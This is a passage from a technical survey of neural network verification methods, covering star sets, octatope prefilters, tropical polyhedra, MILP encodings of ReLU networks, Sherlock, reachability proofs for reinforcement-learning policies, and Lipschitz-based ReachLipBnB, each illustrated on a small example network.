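- h₂ = 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₂

and therefore y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 = x₁ + 1.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂. All three variables range over [−1, 1], so y₁ lies in [−0.5, 3.5]. The upper limit matches the linear relaxation from the earlier section. The lower limit is worse than interval arithmetic, which gives the exact value 0.5. At the input (−1, 0), for example, the lower lines allow both hidden neurons to output −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

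The approximate star method replaces the parallelogram with the tightest triangle. According to *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025), each unstable neuron adds one kernel variable for its output and three constraints, one for each side of the triangle. The method keeps a single set at each layer, while the exact method splits the set and adds no variables.

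| Method | Sets at the output | Range of y₁ | Guaranteed y₁ − y₂ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 1 | [−0.5, 3.5] | −1.5 | 14 |
| Approximate star | 1 | [0.5, 3.5] | 0.5 | 7 |
| Exact stars | 4 | [0.5, 2.5] | 0.5 | 4 |

The zonotope fails to prove robustness because its margin, x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 + e₂, can fall to −1.5. The four exact stars are the output triangle, two of its edges and one of its corners.

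### Turning an offset into a shipping problem

Star sets require solving a linear program to find each neuron's range, and there may be thousands of sets. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) presents an optimised version of the exact method, and Bak and colleagues identify these linear programs as its remaining bottleneck. Hexatopes and octatopes restrict the kernel so that a more specialised algorithm can compute the ranges.

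Maximising w·α over a hexagonal kernel is a linear program, so nonnegative weights on the constraints give an upper bound if the weighted left-hand sides add up to w·α. Using αᵢ − αⱼ ≤ b with weight λ adds λ to the coefficient of αᵢ, subtracts λ from that of αⱼ, and adds λb to the bound. This is equivalent to shipping λ units of goods from node j to node i at a cost of b per unit. Each variable is a node that must receive wᵢ units in total, or send out |wᵢ| units if wᵢ is negative. An extra node represents the constant zero, so that a bound on a single variable can also be written as a difference. The minimum shipping cost equals the maximum of w·α. Any other shipment that meets the demands costs at least as much, so its cost is still a sound offset.

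In the small network, for example, the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 when h₂ is on. Bounding it from below means maximising 2x₂ − 2x₁, so two units must travel from node x₁ to node x₂. Without the cut, they must go through the zero node, using −x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. Each leg adds 1 per unit to the bound on 2x₂ − 2x₁, for a total of 4, so the margin is at least −3.5. The cut x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 provides a direct route that adds 0, which raises the guaranteed margin to 0.5. β-CROWN reached the same bound with the multiplier β = 2, which here is the number of units sent along the direct route.

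Octatopes need one more step because their constraints can bound sums of two variables as well as differences. The standard conversion replaces each variable αᵢ with two, αᵢ⁺ for its value and αᵢ⁻ for its negative. The constraint αᵢ + αⱼ ≤ b becomes αᵢ⁺ − αⱼ⁻ ≤ b and αⱼ⁺ − αᵢ⁻ ≤ b, and αᵢ ≤ b becomes αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻ ≤ 2b. Setting αᵢ = (αᵢ⁺ − αᵢ⁻)/2 recovers a point that satisfies the original constraints. The flow problem therefore has about twice as many nodes.

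Minimum-cost flow has strongly polynomial algorithms, meaning the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of nodes and routes, not on the size of the costs or demands. Bak and colleagues note that nobody knew of such an algorithm for general linear programs. They describe the out-of-kilter algorithm in detail, but its time bound grows with the largest demand, so their strongly polynomial result uses another algorithm they cite, which Goldberg and Tarjan published in 1989.

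### What a cut costs

At the second operation, the restricted kernels cannot store every cut exactly. In the small network, the two cuts are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. An octagonal kernel can store both exactly, a hexagonal one only the second, and a box neither. Trained weights rarely produce cuts with such simple coefficients, so even an octagonal kernel can rarely store them exactly.

Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ + 2x₂. Requiring it to be positive cuts the input square in half, leaving an area of 2. The tightest octagon around this half has area 2.5, while the tightest hexagon and box both have area 3. The hexagon is no tighter than the box because its slanted sides bound only the difference x₁ − x₂. If the neuron's input were x₁ − 2x₂, the hexagon would be as tight as the octagon.

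After a cut, the verifier can use domain contraction to find the tightest octagon. It maximises every octagon direction over the part of the old kernel that satisfies the new constraint. With p variables, this takes 2p² linear programs, or 50 when p = 5. The flow algorithm can't solve them because the new constraint doesn't have the required form. Skipping domain contraction is also sound, since ignoring a cut only leaves the set larger.

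Bak and colleagues keep the stars, because enlarging the kernel would make an exact analysis inexact. They carry an octatope alongside each star as a prefilter. If the octatope shows that a neuron is always on or always off, the verifier can skip the linear program over the star. Otherwise it solves the linear program as usual, so the prefilter can change only the running time, not the answer.

The idea came from star methods that used zonotopes in the same way, such as the one in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*. Suppose both neurons in the small network are on and a later neuron receives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. A zonotope that ignores the cuts allows values from −2 to 2, so it doesn't show whether the neuron needs a split. After contraction, the zonotope's box has x₁ ≥ 0, so the neuron is never off and needs no split.

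### Fewer linear programs for ranges, more for cuts

Bak and colleagues tested the prefilters on seven combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property. They counted linear programs instead of reporting total running times, because times also depend on the solver and the quality of the code. These are the counts for network 1–6 and property 3:

| Prefilter | For neuron ranges | For contraction | Total |
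|---|---|---|---|
| None, stars only | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Zonotope, ignoring cuts | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Zonotope with contraction | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope with contraction | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope with contraction | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

Even a perfect prefilter would leave 1,886 linear programs, one for each neuron range that actually crosses zero, and the octatope comes closest to that number. But it avoids only 811 more linear programs than the contracted zonotope, and contracting it requires over 100,000 extra ones. In all seven tests, the octatope had the highest total, even higher than using no prefilter, and the zonotope that ignores cuts had the lowest.

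Part of this may come from the implementation. With five variables, a box has 10 faces and a hexagon has 30, which matches the ratio between the zonotope's and hexatope's contraction counts. An octagon has 50 faces, five times as many as a box, but the octatope's count is nine times the zonotope's. Converting to differences writes each two-variable constraint twice, giving 90 constraints, so the program probably solved many problems twice. Removing the duplicates would cut the contraction count to about 64,000, still far more than the prefilter saves.

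The flow solver was also slower in practice. On network 2–7 with property 4, the program optimised over octagonal constraints 38,748 times. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, took 0.17 milliseconds per call, while the flow solver in NetworkX, a Python library, took about 1.9 milliseconds and failed on 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems. Gurobi is highly tuned and NetworkX is a general-purpose library, so the comparison doesn't show that flow algorithms are inherently slower. Bak and colleagues expect that improving flow solvers and speeding up contraction will be easier than speeding up linear programming. Their experiments show that octatopes give tighter neuron ranges, but not that they save time overall.

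According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Bak's star-set tool, nnenum, later added quick bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN, alongside its zonotopes.

### How many stars, and how long they take

*NNV*, a 2020 paper that Bak co-wrote, reports that exact star analysis proved property 4 on ACAS Xu network 1–2 in 40.6 seconds, producing 13,143 stars. Zonotopes took 0.10 seconds and the approximate star took 0.64 seconds, but both results were inconclusive. ReluVal, which halves input ranges, proved the property in 1.13 seconds, while Reluplex, an early exact solver, needed 1,267 seconds.

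Antal and colleagues wrote a separate implementation in C++ and also found 13,143 stars on this network. The two programs also give the same counts on networks 1–3 and 1–6, 9,837 and 4,443 stars, which is good evidence that both enumerate the pieces correctly. Some properties are much harder than others. Property 4 took 98 seconds on average with eight threads, while property 1 took almost ten hours. On property 2, the runs for three networks reached the 48-hour limit.

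Their main improvement is support for every piecewise-linear activation function and for inputs with no upper or lower limit. To test unbounded inputs, they removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed from property 4. On network 3–5, the number of exact stars rose from 3,630 to 6,444 and the time from 49 to 102 seconds, but the proof still succeeded. The approximate star method took 473 seconds instead of 23 and failed to prove the property, as it did on every network with the unbounded input. An exact split leaves only one of its two pieces unbounded, but the approximate method keeps everything in one unbounded set, so later neurons have unbounded ranges too.

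Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, compare three versions of the star method on 20 ACAS Xu tasks for property 3, with a limit of 15 minutes each:

| Star method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 |

The approximate method proved more properties than the exact one because it always finished, in 0.69 seconds on average. The relaxed method replaces some of the linear programs for neuron ranges with quicker, looser estimates. This cut the average time to 0.30 seconds, but the method proved only one of the ten properties that the approximate method had proved, a poor tradeoff on networks this small. All three versions fall well short of α,β-CROWN, which solved every ACAS Xu task in the 2026 competition.

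Most of the new work in NNV3 applies stars to other problems. VolumeStar handles video and three-dimensional images, and GraphStar handles networks that operate on graphs, such as models of power grids. ModelStar lets the network's weights vary, which can represent the rounding from compressing a network to save memory. On a digit classifier, Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer change by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. With ModelStar, they proved that 69 of 100 images would still be classified correctly, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Perturbing wide layers, or several layers at once, adds many kernel variables and makes the linear programs much slower to solve.

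### Tropical polyhedra: exact ReLUs, approximate weights

Star sets handle affine layers easily but have difficulty with ReLUs. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (Goubault, Palumby and colleagues, 2021) reverses this by using tropical algebra, in which taking a maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication. The function max(0, a) is linear in this algebra, so a tropical polyhedron passes through a ReLU with no error. Ordinary weighted sums are not linear in it, so the method has to enclose the output of each affine layer.

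It can do this without linear programming. If the inputs lie in a box, every octagon direction on the inputs and the layer's values is a linear function of the inputs. For two neurons with weights w₁ⱼ and w₂ⱼ and biases b₁ and b₂,

a₁ + a₂ = Σⱼ (w₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼ)xⱼ + b₁ + b₂.

Its maximum over the box can be computed in one line of arithmetic, as at the end of a backward pass. Doing this for every octagon direction gives the tightest octagon around the layer. The printed formula for sums omits the biases, which happen to cancel in the paper's example. In the small network, a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, so the bound on the sum is 2, while bounding the two neurons separately gives 4.

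The small network's hidden layer is also one of Goubault and colleagues' test cases. Their implementation bounds both hidden values within [0, 2] but misses h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, because its tropical polyhedra encode differences and not sums. They note that an octagon-based version could represent this inequality, but leave it for other work. The inequality follows from two constraints in the octagon, a₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and a₂ + x₂ ≤ 1, whose left-hand sides both equal x₁. Both constraints still hold when a₁ and a₂ are replaced by zero. Since each hidden value is either the matching a or zero, h₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and h₂ + x₂ ≤ 1. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which yields the exact bound y₁ ≤ 2.5 with no splitting.

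Tropical polyhedra can also be non-convex. Goubault and colleagues' main example contains the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Its output is 0 when x₁ is negative and lies between 0 and x₁ otherwise. They want to prove that the output stays below 0.5 whenever |x₁| ≤ 0.25. A convex enclosure of the whole graph can't prove this because it allows 0.625 at x₁ = 0.25. The tropical polyhedron can, because it fits the graph exactly. However, a verifier that knows the property in advance can prove it without tropical polyhedra by restricting x₁ to [−0.25, 0.25] from the start. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 0.25.

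The method is fast only when it describes a tropical polyhedron by its corners alone or by its inequalities alone. Analyzing a controller with 105 neurons took 0.75 seconds with corners alone. Switching between the two descriptions took 815 seconds, partly because that version ran on slower software. Corners alone are enough for one hidden layer, but combining several layers precisely also requires the inequalities. On a network with five hidden layers and only 59 neurons, using both took 28 minutes.

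Hybrid zonotopes can also represent a non-convex output set. They extend zonotopes with linear constraints and with variables that can only be −1 or 1, which record whether each unstable ReLU is on or off. One hybrid zonotope can therefore replace a collection of exact stars. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the size of the description grows in proportion to the number of unstable ReLUs, and using the triangle relaxation for some of these ReLUs keeps the size within a chosen limit. Computing an offset is still difficult, because maximising over the two-valued variables is a mixed-integer program.

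## Exact faces by mixed-integer programming: Sherlock and reinforcement-learning policies

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can also describe a whole ReLU network exactly without a hybrid zonotope, using one two-valued variable per unstable neuron. Maximising c·y subject to its constraints gives the exact value of the support function ρ(c). The resulting face touches the output set, so it has no bounding error, but computing it can take far longer than computing a relaxed bound.

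### A ReLU as four inequalities

Suppose a neuron's input a lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and let t be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. The neuron's output h must satisfy:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u·t
- h ≤ a − l(1 − t)

If t = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ a. Combined with the second, this gives h = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0. If t = 0, the third forces h = 0, and the second then requires a ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore allow only h = ReLU(a). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves this equivalence for any valid l and u. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) calls the trick standard in optimisation. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) credits the version for networks to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017).

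In the small network, the mixed-integer program for the face that bounds y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 has two binary variables, which give four cases. With both neurons on, y₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. With only h₁ on, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which has a maximum of 2.5 at (1, 1). With only h₂ on, the maximum is also 2.5, at (1, −1). With both off, y₁ = 0.5. The exact offset is the largest of these values, 2.5.

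A solver doesn't have to check every case. It first lets t take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. Eliminating t from the inequalities gives h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation, so the first bound on y₁ is again 3.5. The solver then uses branch and bound on the binary variables, solving a linear program for each bound.

The limits l and u affect both speed and soundness. Replacing them with −10 and 10 doesn't change the final answer, but it raises the first bound on y₁ from 3.5 to 11.5, so the solver has more work to do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out this weakness of loose limits. Limits that are too narrow are worse, because they exclude real inputs. With −1 and 1, the largest y₂ comes out as 1, although the input (1, 1) gives 2. The limits therefore need their own proof.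 *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes the most precise option, which is to maximise and minimise each neuron's input with the same kind of program, layer by layer. This takes two MILPs per neuron before work on the face can start, so a faster method such as interval arithmetic often has to supply the limits.

### Why the time can double with each neuron

A network with k unstable neurons has k binary variables and up to 2ᵏ cases, which is over a billion for k = 30. If the relaxed bounds are too loose to rule out many branches, each extra unstable neuron can double the work. The hardness results described earlier make it unlikely that a better solver could avoid this exponential growth for all networks.

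Small instances of a hard problem can still be easy. Soltanalian encoded 18 random logical formulas as networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs and maximised each one with a MILP, matching the known maxima to within 10⁻¹⁴. Those formulas had only four to seven variables, and the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on along a line in the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. A thousand neurons therefore have at most 500,501 on-off patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Froese and colleagues prove that an enumeration bound, which also has the number of inputs in its exponent, is essentially optimal.

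Some unstable neurons don't need a binary variable. Bounding the small network's margin from below means maximising y₂ − y₁ = −2h₂ − 0.5, so h₂ should be as small as possible. The inequalities h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ keep h₂ from falling below its true ReLU value, so an ordinary linear program gives the exact offset of −0.5. Xu and colleagues generalise this. In the last hidden layer, only neurons with positive coefficients need binary variables when maximising, and only those with negative coefficients need them when minimising. Computing both limits of an output therefore takes half as many binary variables on average. They prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP.

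Their verifier, LayerABS, avoids this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last. With the tighter ranges it finds, it can prove that more neurons in later layers are always on or always off, and drop them from the search. LayerABS reduced timeouts by up to 40% and running time by up to 66.7% compared with β-CROWN. Without the layer-by-layer tightening, the new encoding took up to 34.4% less time than a standard MILP.

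### Sherlock: search from below, proof from above

Dutta and colleagues use the MILP in a tool called Sherlock, which computes the range of a network's output on a polyhedral input set. One of them, Sriram Sankaranarayanan, also co-wrote the 2005 paper on template directions in program analysis. A single MILP could find the maximum directly, but this can take very long, so Sherlock alternates between a quick search and a yes-or-no question:

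1. Run the network on a point from the input set. Its output is a lower limit on the maximum.
2. Improve the point by local search. The network is linear on the region of inputs that switch on the same neurons, so a linear program can find the best point there. Continue from that point until the gains become too small.
3. Add a tolerance δ to the best output so far, and use a MILP to check whether any input reaches this higher value.
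4. If one does, go back to step 2 from that input. If none does, the higher value is a valid offset.

The offset is never below the true maximum and is at most δ above it. The loop must end, because every return to step 2 raises the lower limit by at least δ and the network's output is bounded.

In the small network, suppose Sherlock starts from the sample (0.9, 0.1), where both neurons are on and y₁ = 2.3. One linear program moves the point to x₁ = 1, where y₁ = 2.5. With δ = 0.001, the MILP finds no input that reaches 2.501, so 2.501 becomes the offset. From (−0.5, 0), the local search couldn't improve y₁, because both neurons are off and small changes to the input don't affect the output. The MILP would have to find a better input before the search could continue. If time runs out during the last MILP, Sherlock has only a lower limit on the maximum of y₁, which doesn't prove that a face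 is valid.

Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on random networks with inputs in [−1, 1], using 100 networks of each type and a limit of 20 minutes per network. They compared it with the exact solver Reluplex. These are some of the results:

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Nonzero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Average time | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 neurons | 50% | 100 | 0.5 s | 66 |
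| 10 | 5 of 10 neurons | 50% | 91 | 17 s | 7 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 neurons | 50% | 64 | 40 s | 12 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 neurons | 5% | 99 | 7 s | 32 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 neurons | 20% | 8 | 355 s | 0 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 neurons | 50% | 0 | – | 0 |

The last three rows have the same number of neurons, so the differences between them come from the number of connections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reluplex, which doesn't compute ranges. Dutta and colleagues had to call it repeatedly to narrow down each range, and many of its runs stopped with an error before the time limit.

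Sherlock did much better on trained networks with two inputs. It took 8 minutes on a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons, and just under 10 minutes on one with six layers of 250 neurons each. It also bounded the output of a controller with three inputs and 500 neurons. For a digit classifier with 350 hidden neurons, Dutta and colleagues let a block of 5 × 10 pixels vary in one corner of an image of a 5. The score for 5 stayed above 9.62, and no other score exceeded 5.71. These ranges don't overlap, so a box template is enough to prove robustness.

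These results are from 2017, when 300 neurons could be a serious obstacle. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, the leading competition tools now combine bound propagation with branch and bound instead of relying on a compact MILP alone. Some still use a MILP solver to generate cuts, which are extra inequalities linking several neurons.

### Sets of states for a learned controller

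In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward. The trained network, called a policy, takes the state of a system as input, such as the distance to the car in front, and outputs an action, which affects the next state. Proving such a system safe requires checking more than a single decision, because an action may lead to an unsafe state many steps later.

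Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, enclose all the states the system can be in after each step. They use a union of template polyhedra, all with the same face directions. (Some of them are unbounded, so they aren't polytopes in the strict sense.) Starting from the set of initial states, the method computes the next set as follows:

1. Take one polyhedron from the current set and one action. If the system has several modes of motion, such as a ball falling and a ball bouncing, take one mode as well.
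2. Write a MILP that contains the polyhedron's inequalities, the ReLU encoding, the condition that the chosen action has the highest score, and the equation for the next state. It can also include a range of sensor errors or disturbances.
3. For each template direction, maximise it over the next state. The maxima are the offsets of a new polyhedron.
4. Repeat for every combination of polyhedron, action and mode, and collect the results.

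Treating each action separately keeps some of the non-convexity that a single polyhedron would fill in. For example, a policy that either brakes or accelerates produces two groups of next states, and each group gets its own enclosure.

If the system's equations are linear, every new face touches the states it encloses. For nonlinear equations, the method divides the range of the relevant variables into small cells, uses interval arithmetic to bound the next state from each cell, and adds integer variables to select the cell. The resulting offsets are sound but no longer exact.

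### A proof for unlimited time

Call the initial set X₀ and the following sets X₁, X₂ and so on. Bacci and colleagues' method stops with a proof of safety when no set so far contains a bad state and the newest set, Xₖ, lies inside the union R of the earlier ones. Every state in R then moves to a state in R, because each set leads into the next and Xₖ is itself inside R. Since the system starts in R, it never leaves R and never reaches a bad state.

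The enclosure may contain states the system never reaches, as long as they aren't bad and their successors also lie in R. If an enclosure contains a bad state, the method stops without an answer, since that state may be unreachable. The method may also run forever without finding a set that lies inside the earlier ones.

This changes what makes a good template. In the cruise-control test, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. A box template bounds the two cars' positions separately but does not directly bound the distance between them, so the enclosure soon includes states where the cars crash. An octagon template bounds the distance and avoids these false crashes. However, it also bounds each car's position, and because both cars keep moving down the road, the method never finds a new set that lies inside the earlier ones.

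Bacci and colleagues solved this with a template of eight directions, which give upper and lower limits on the distance, the difference in speed, the leading car's speed and the following car's acceleration. A full octagon on the system's six variables would have 72 faces. The template leaves out absolute position, so the sets can return to earlier values. Removing faces loosens each enclosure but makes this proof possible.

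For cart-pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, the template was an octagon on the pole's angle and angular speed. It left out the cart's position and speed, so the proof does not show whether the cart stays on its track. The standard templates, boxes and full octagons, failed on every cart-pole policy, but both worked in the third test, where the policy had to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it down with a paddle.

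| Task | Template | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | Eight chosen directions | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | Eight chosen directions | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 | Octagon on angle and angular speed | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
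| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 | Octagon on angle and angular speed | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

The averages cover only successful proofs, and each run had a limit of 300 seconds. Bacci and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that few policies remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The result doesn't establish that, because a failed proof may also mean that the enclosure was too loose or the time limit too short.

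The starting region printed for cruise control can't be the one used for these results. It includes states where the cars are only 30 metres apart and the rear car, which can brake at 1 metre per second squared, is going 8 metres per second faster. The gap would have to shrink by 32 metres before the speeds matched, so the cars would crash even under constant braking. The paper's worked example uses different starting distances, from 20 to 40 metres, so the printed region is probably a mistake.

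The MILPs were small because each policy had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. A successful cruise-control proof ended with 610 polyhedra on average, which required computing at least 4,880 offsets in 171 seconds, or about 0.035 seconds each. The running time therefore depends as much on the number of polyhedra as on how hard any one face is to compute.

Bacci and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which first analyses the network alone to find the range of observations that could lead to each action, then uses those ranges in place of the network. It failed on every policy. Separate ranges, like a box, discard the relationships between observations.

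### Policies that choose at random

Many policies turn their action scores into probabilities with a softmax and sample an action from these probabilities, rather than always choosing the highest-scoring action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, extends the method to such policies and bounds the probability of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps.

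The number of steps is limited because the softmax gives every action some chance in every state. The enclosure must therefore include the results of bad choices as well as good ones. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) considers it highly unlikely that such an enclosure would ever fit inside the earlier ones.

A softmax isn't piecewise linear, so a MILP can't bound the probabilities directly. Bacci and Parker bound each score from above and below, which takes 2k MILPs for k actions, and combine these bounds. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and the others are at their lower limits. For the other scores, the printed formula uses 1 minus the lower limit instead of the lower limit, which can make the upper bound too small. If two scores both range over [0, 1], the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5 for each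 action's probability, but scores of 1 and 0 give the first action a probability of 0.73. Bacci prints the same formula. If the software also uses it, the failure bounds in Bacci and Parker's paper aren't guaranteed.

Even with the correct formula, bounding the scores separately has the same weakness as a box. Suppose the small network's outputs are the scores of two actions. Its exact box allows y₁ = 0.5 together with y₂ = 2, so the lower bound on the first action's probability is only 0.18. But the probability depends only on y₁ − y₂, which is at least 0.5, so the true minimum is 0.62. For two actions, computing the two margin faces, which bound y₁ − y₂ from below and above, would give exact probability bounds with two MILPs instead of four.

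Bacci and Parker split a polyhedron if the probability of some action varies too much across it. They first run the policy on 1,000 sampled states. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than the allowed spread, they don't need to solve a MILP, because the true spread is at least as large. Otherwise, they use MILPs to determine whether the polyhedron is acceptable. They also use the samples to help choose which template direction to cut along.

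The pieces become the states of a finite model in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities. A model checker, a program that analyses all paths through such a model, then computes the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow. To save time, the method can merge a new polyhedron into an older one that contains it. The table gives the results for seven steps of cruise control, with an allowed spread of 0.33:

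| Template | Failure bound, no merging | Time | Failure bound, merging | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.040 | 176 min | 0.084 | 85 min |
| Octagon | 0.031 | 152 min | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Directions fitted to the policy | 0.038 | 113 min | 0.47 | 70 min |

The octagon gives the lowest bound in both cases, although it was useless for the unlimited-time proof on the same kind of task. Over seven steps, the sets don't need to return to earlier values, so tighter faces are an advantage. Bacci and Parker chose the third template's slopes to follow the boundary between the policy's actions. This template reduced the number of polyhedra and took the least time without merging, but its bound became much worse with merging. They suspect that its polyhedra cover large areas that eventually overlap with bad states.

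For the bouncing ball, octagons gave an upper bound of zero on the failure probability over 20 steps from a large starting region, in 33 minutes. Boxes gave a bound of 0.63 in about the same time with merging, and 0.006 in 91 minutes without it. On an inverted pendulum with three actions, only boxes finished within the three-hour limit, giving a bound of 0.057 over six steps.

### Where exact methods stand among policy verifiers

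In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini distinguish checks of a single decision from checks over many steps. For single decisions, they find that bound propagation consistently outpaces exact solvers as the number of properties grows, and they name α,β-CROWN among the tools that scale best. Checks over many steps have no standard benchmarks, so nobody can rank those methods in the same way. They consider scalability the main bottleneck for these checks and list behaviour over unlimited time among the open problems. The survey cites neither of the template-polyhedra papers on reinforcement learning.

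Gross and Spieker (2024) object in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that these methods don't scale well to policies with many layers and neurons. Their alternative runs the policy on every state it can reach and records the action probabilities, so it needs no encoding of the network. It handled a simplified climbing game with 40,960 states in about 22 minutes. However, it requires a finite list of states, whereas a single template polyhedron can cover infinitely many positions and speeds.

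Newer work covers both kinds of guarantee. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to systems with neural controllers and defines safety over a fixed number of steps. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) looks for the largest set of states in which a suitable controller could keep a system forever. Here the network is part of the system model, which the method bounds with simple functions of the control input. To test whether the system can stay in the set, the method uses these bounds to divide the possible controls into finitely many groups, where all controls in a group give the same answer. It then checks one control from each group, without solving an optimisation problem.

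## Directions taken from samples, faces proved by Lipschitz bounds: ReachLipBnB

Computing an exact offset with a MILP requires a complete description of the network. Computing it to within a chosen tolerance ε requires only the network's outputs at a list of points and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast c·f(x) can change as x moves. Such a constant also exists for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which a MILP can't represent exactly.

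Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use this idea to enclose the states of systems with neural controllers. For each time step, their method does the following:

1. Take simulated runs of the system and use the states they reach to choose the face directions.
2. For each direction, compute a proven upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant.
3. Split the input box into pieces and bound c·f(x) on each piece, until the offset is within ε of a value the network really reaches.

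### The value at the centre plus L times half the diagonal

Let m be the centre of a box whose sides have widths w₁, …, wₙ. The definition of L gives

c·f(x) ≤ c·f(m) + L‖x − m‖,

where ‖x − m‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The corners are the points of a box farthest from its centre, at a distance of half the diagonal, r = ½√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). So c·f(m) + Lr is a valid upper bound on the whole box. Computing it takes a single run of the network, with no backward pass.

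In the small network, y₁ changes fastest where both hidden neurons are on. There y₁ = 2x₁ + 0.5, so L = 2. The output at the centre (0, 0) is 0.5 and half the diagonal is √2, so the bound is 0.5 + 2√2 ≈ 3.33. With four equal boxes, half the diagonal is 0.71 and the largest output at a centre is 1.5, so the bound is 2.91. Sixteen boxes give 2.71. These bounds are slightly tighter than the 3.5, 3.0 and 2.75 from linear relaxation with the same boxes.

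The bound for the margin face is much looser. The margin is 2h₂ + 0.5, which can change by up to L = 2√2 per unit of distance, so the guaranteed margin on the full square is 0.5 − 2√2·√2 = −3.5. On half the square h₂ is 0 and the margin is constant, but the method uses the same L there. If it splits the square into equal boxes, it needs a 9 × 9 grid to prove y₁ > y₂, while linear relaxation with a lower slope of 0 proves it without splitting.

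### How samples help the search, and why they can't spoil it

ReachLipBnB uses branch and bound, splitting the boxes with the highest upper bounds first, up to 512 at a time in the experiments. It cuts each of these across its longest side, and discards any box whose upper bound is below a value the network is known to reach.

For the face that bounds y₁ from above, halving the range of x₁ gives a right half with a bound of 3.74. This is higher than the 3.33 for the full square because the half is long and thin and its centre value is higher. The old bound still holds on any part of the square, so the program keeps 3.33. Cutting the right half again gives two squares with a bound of 2.91 each. The left half has a bound of 2.74, so the bounds on these three pieces prove y₁ ≤ 3.

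Now suppose the program also cuts the left half into two squares, each with an upper bound of 1.91. The largest centre value so far is only 1.5, so the centres alone don't justify discarding these squares. The program can discard them because y₁ = 2.3 at the sample (0.9, 0.1). If all the samples had come from the far left of the original square, where y₁ = 0.5, the program would have kept both squares for longer and done more work.

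A bad sample can't make the face unsound. Suppose the program discards a piece only if the piece's upper bound on c·f is below s, and let the offset d be the larger of s and the highest bound among the pieces it keeps. Every input x lies in some piece. If the program kept that piece, c·f(x) is at most the piece's bound, which is at most d. If the program discarded it, c·f(x) is below s, which is also at most d. So c·f(x) ≤ d for every input, regardless of where s came from.

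When s is the output at an actual input, it is also at most ρ(c). The search stops once d ≤ s + ε, so the offset is then within ε of the smallest valid one. The search must stop because any piece with half-diagonal at most ε/L has a bound at most ε above the value at its centre.

### Directions from principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. ReachLipBnB applies PCA to the simulated states at each time step. In n dimensions, the n directions and their opposites give a box with 2n faces, rotated to fit those states.

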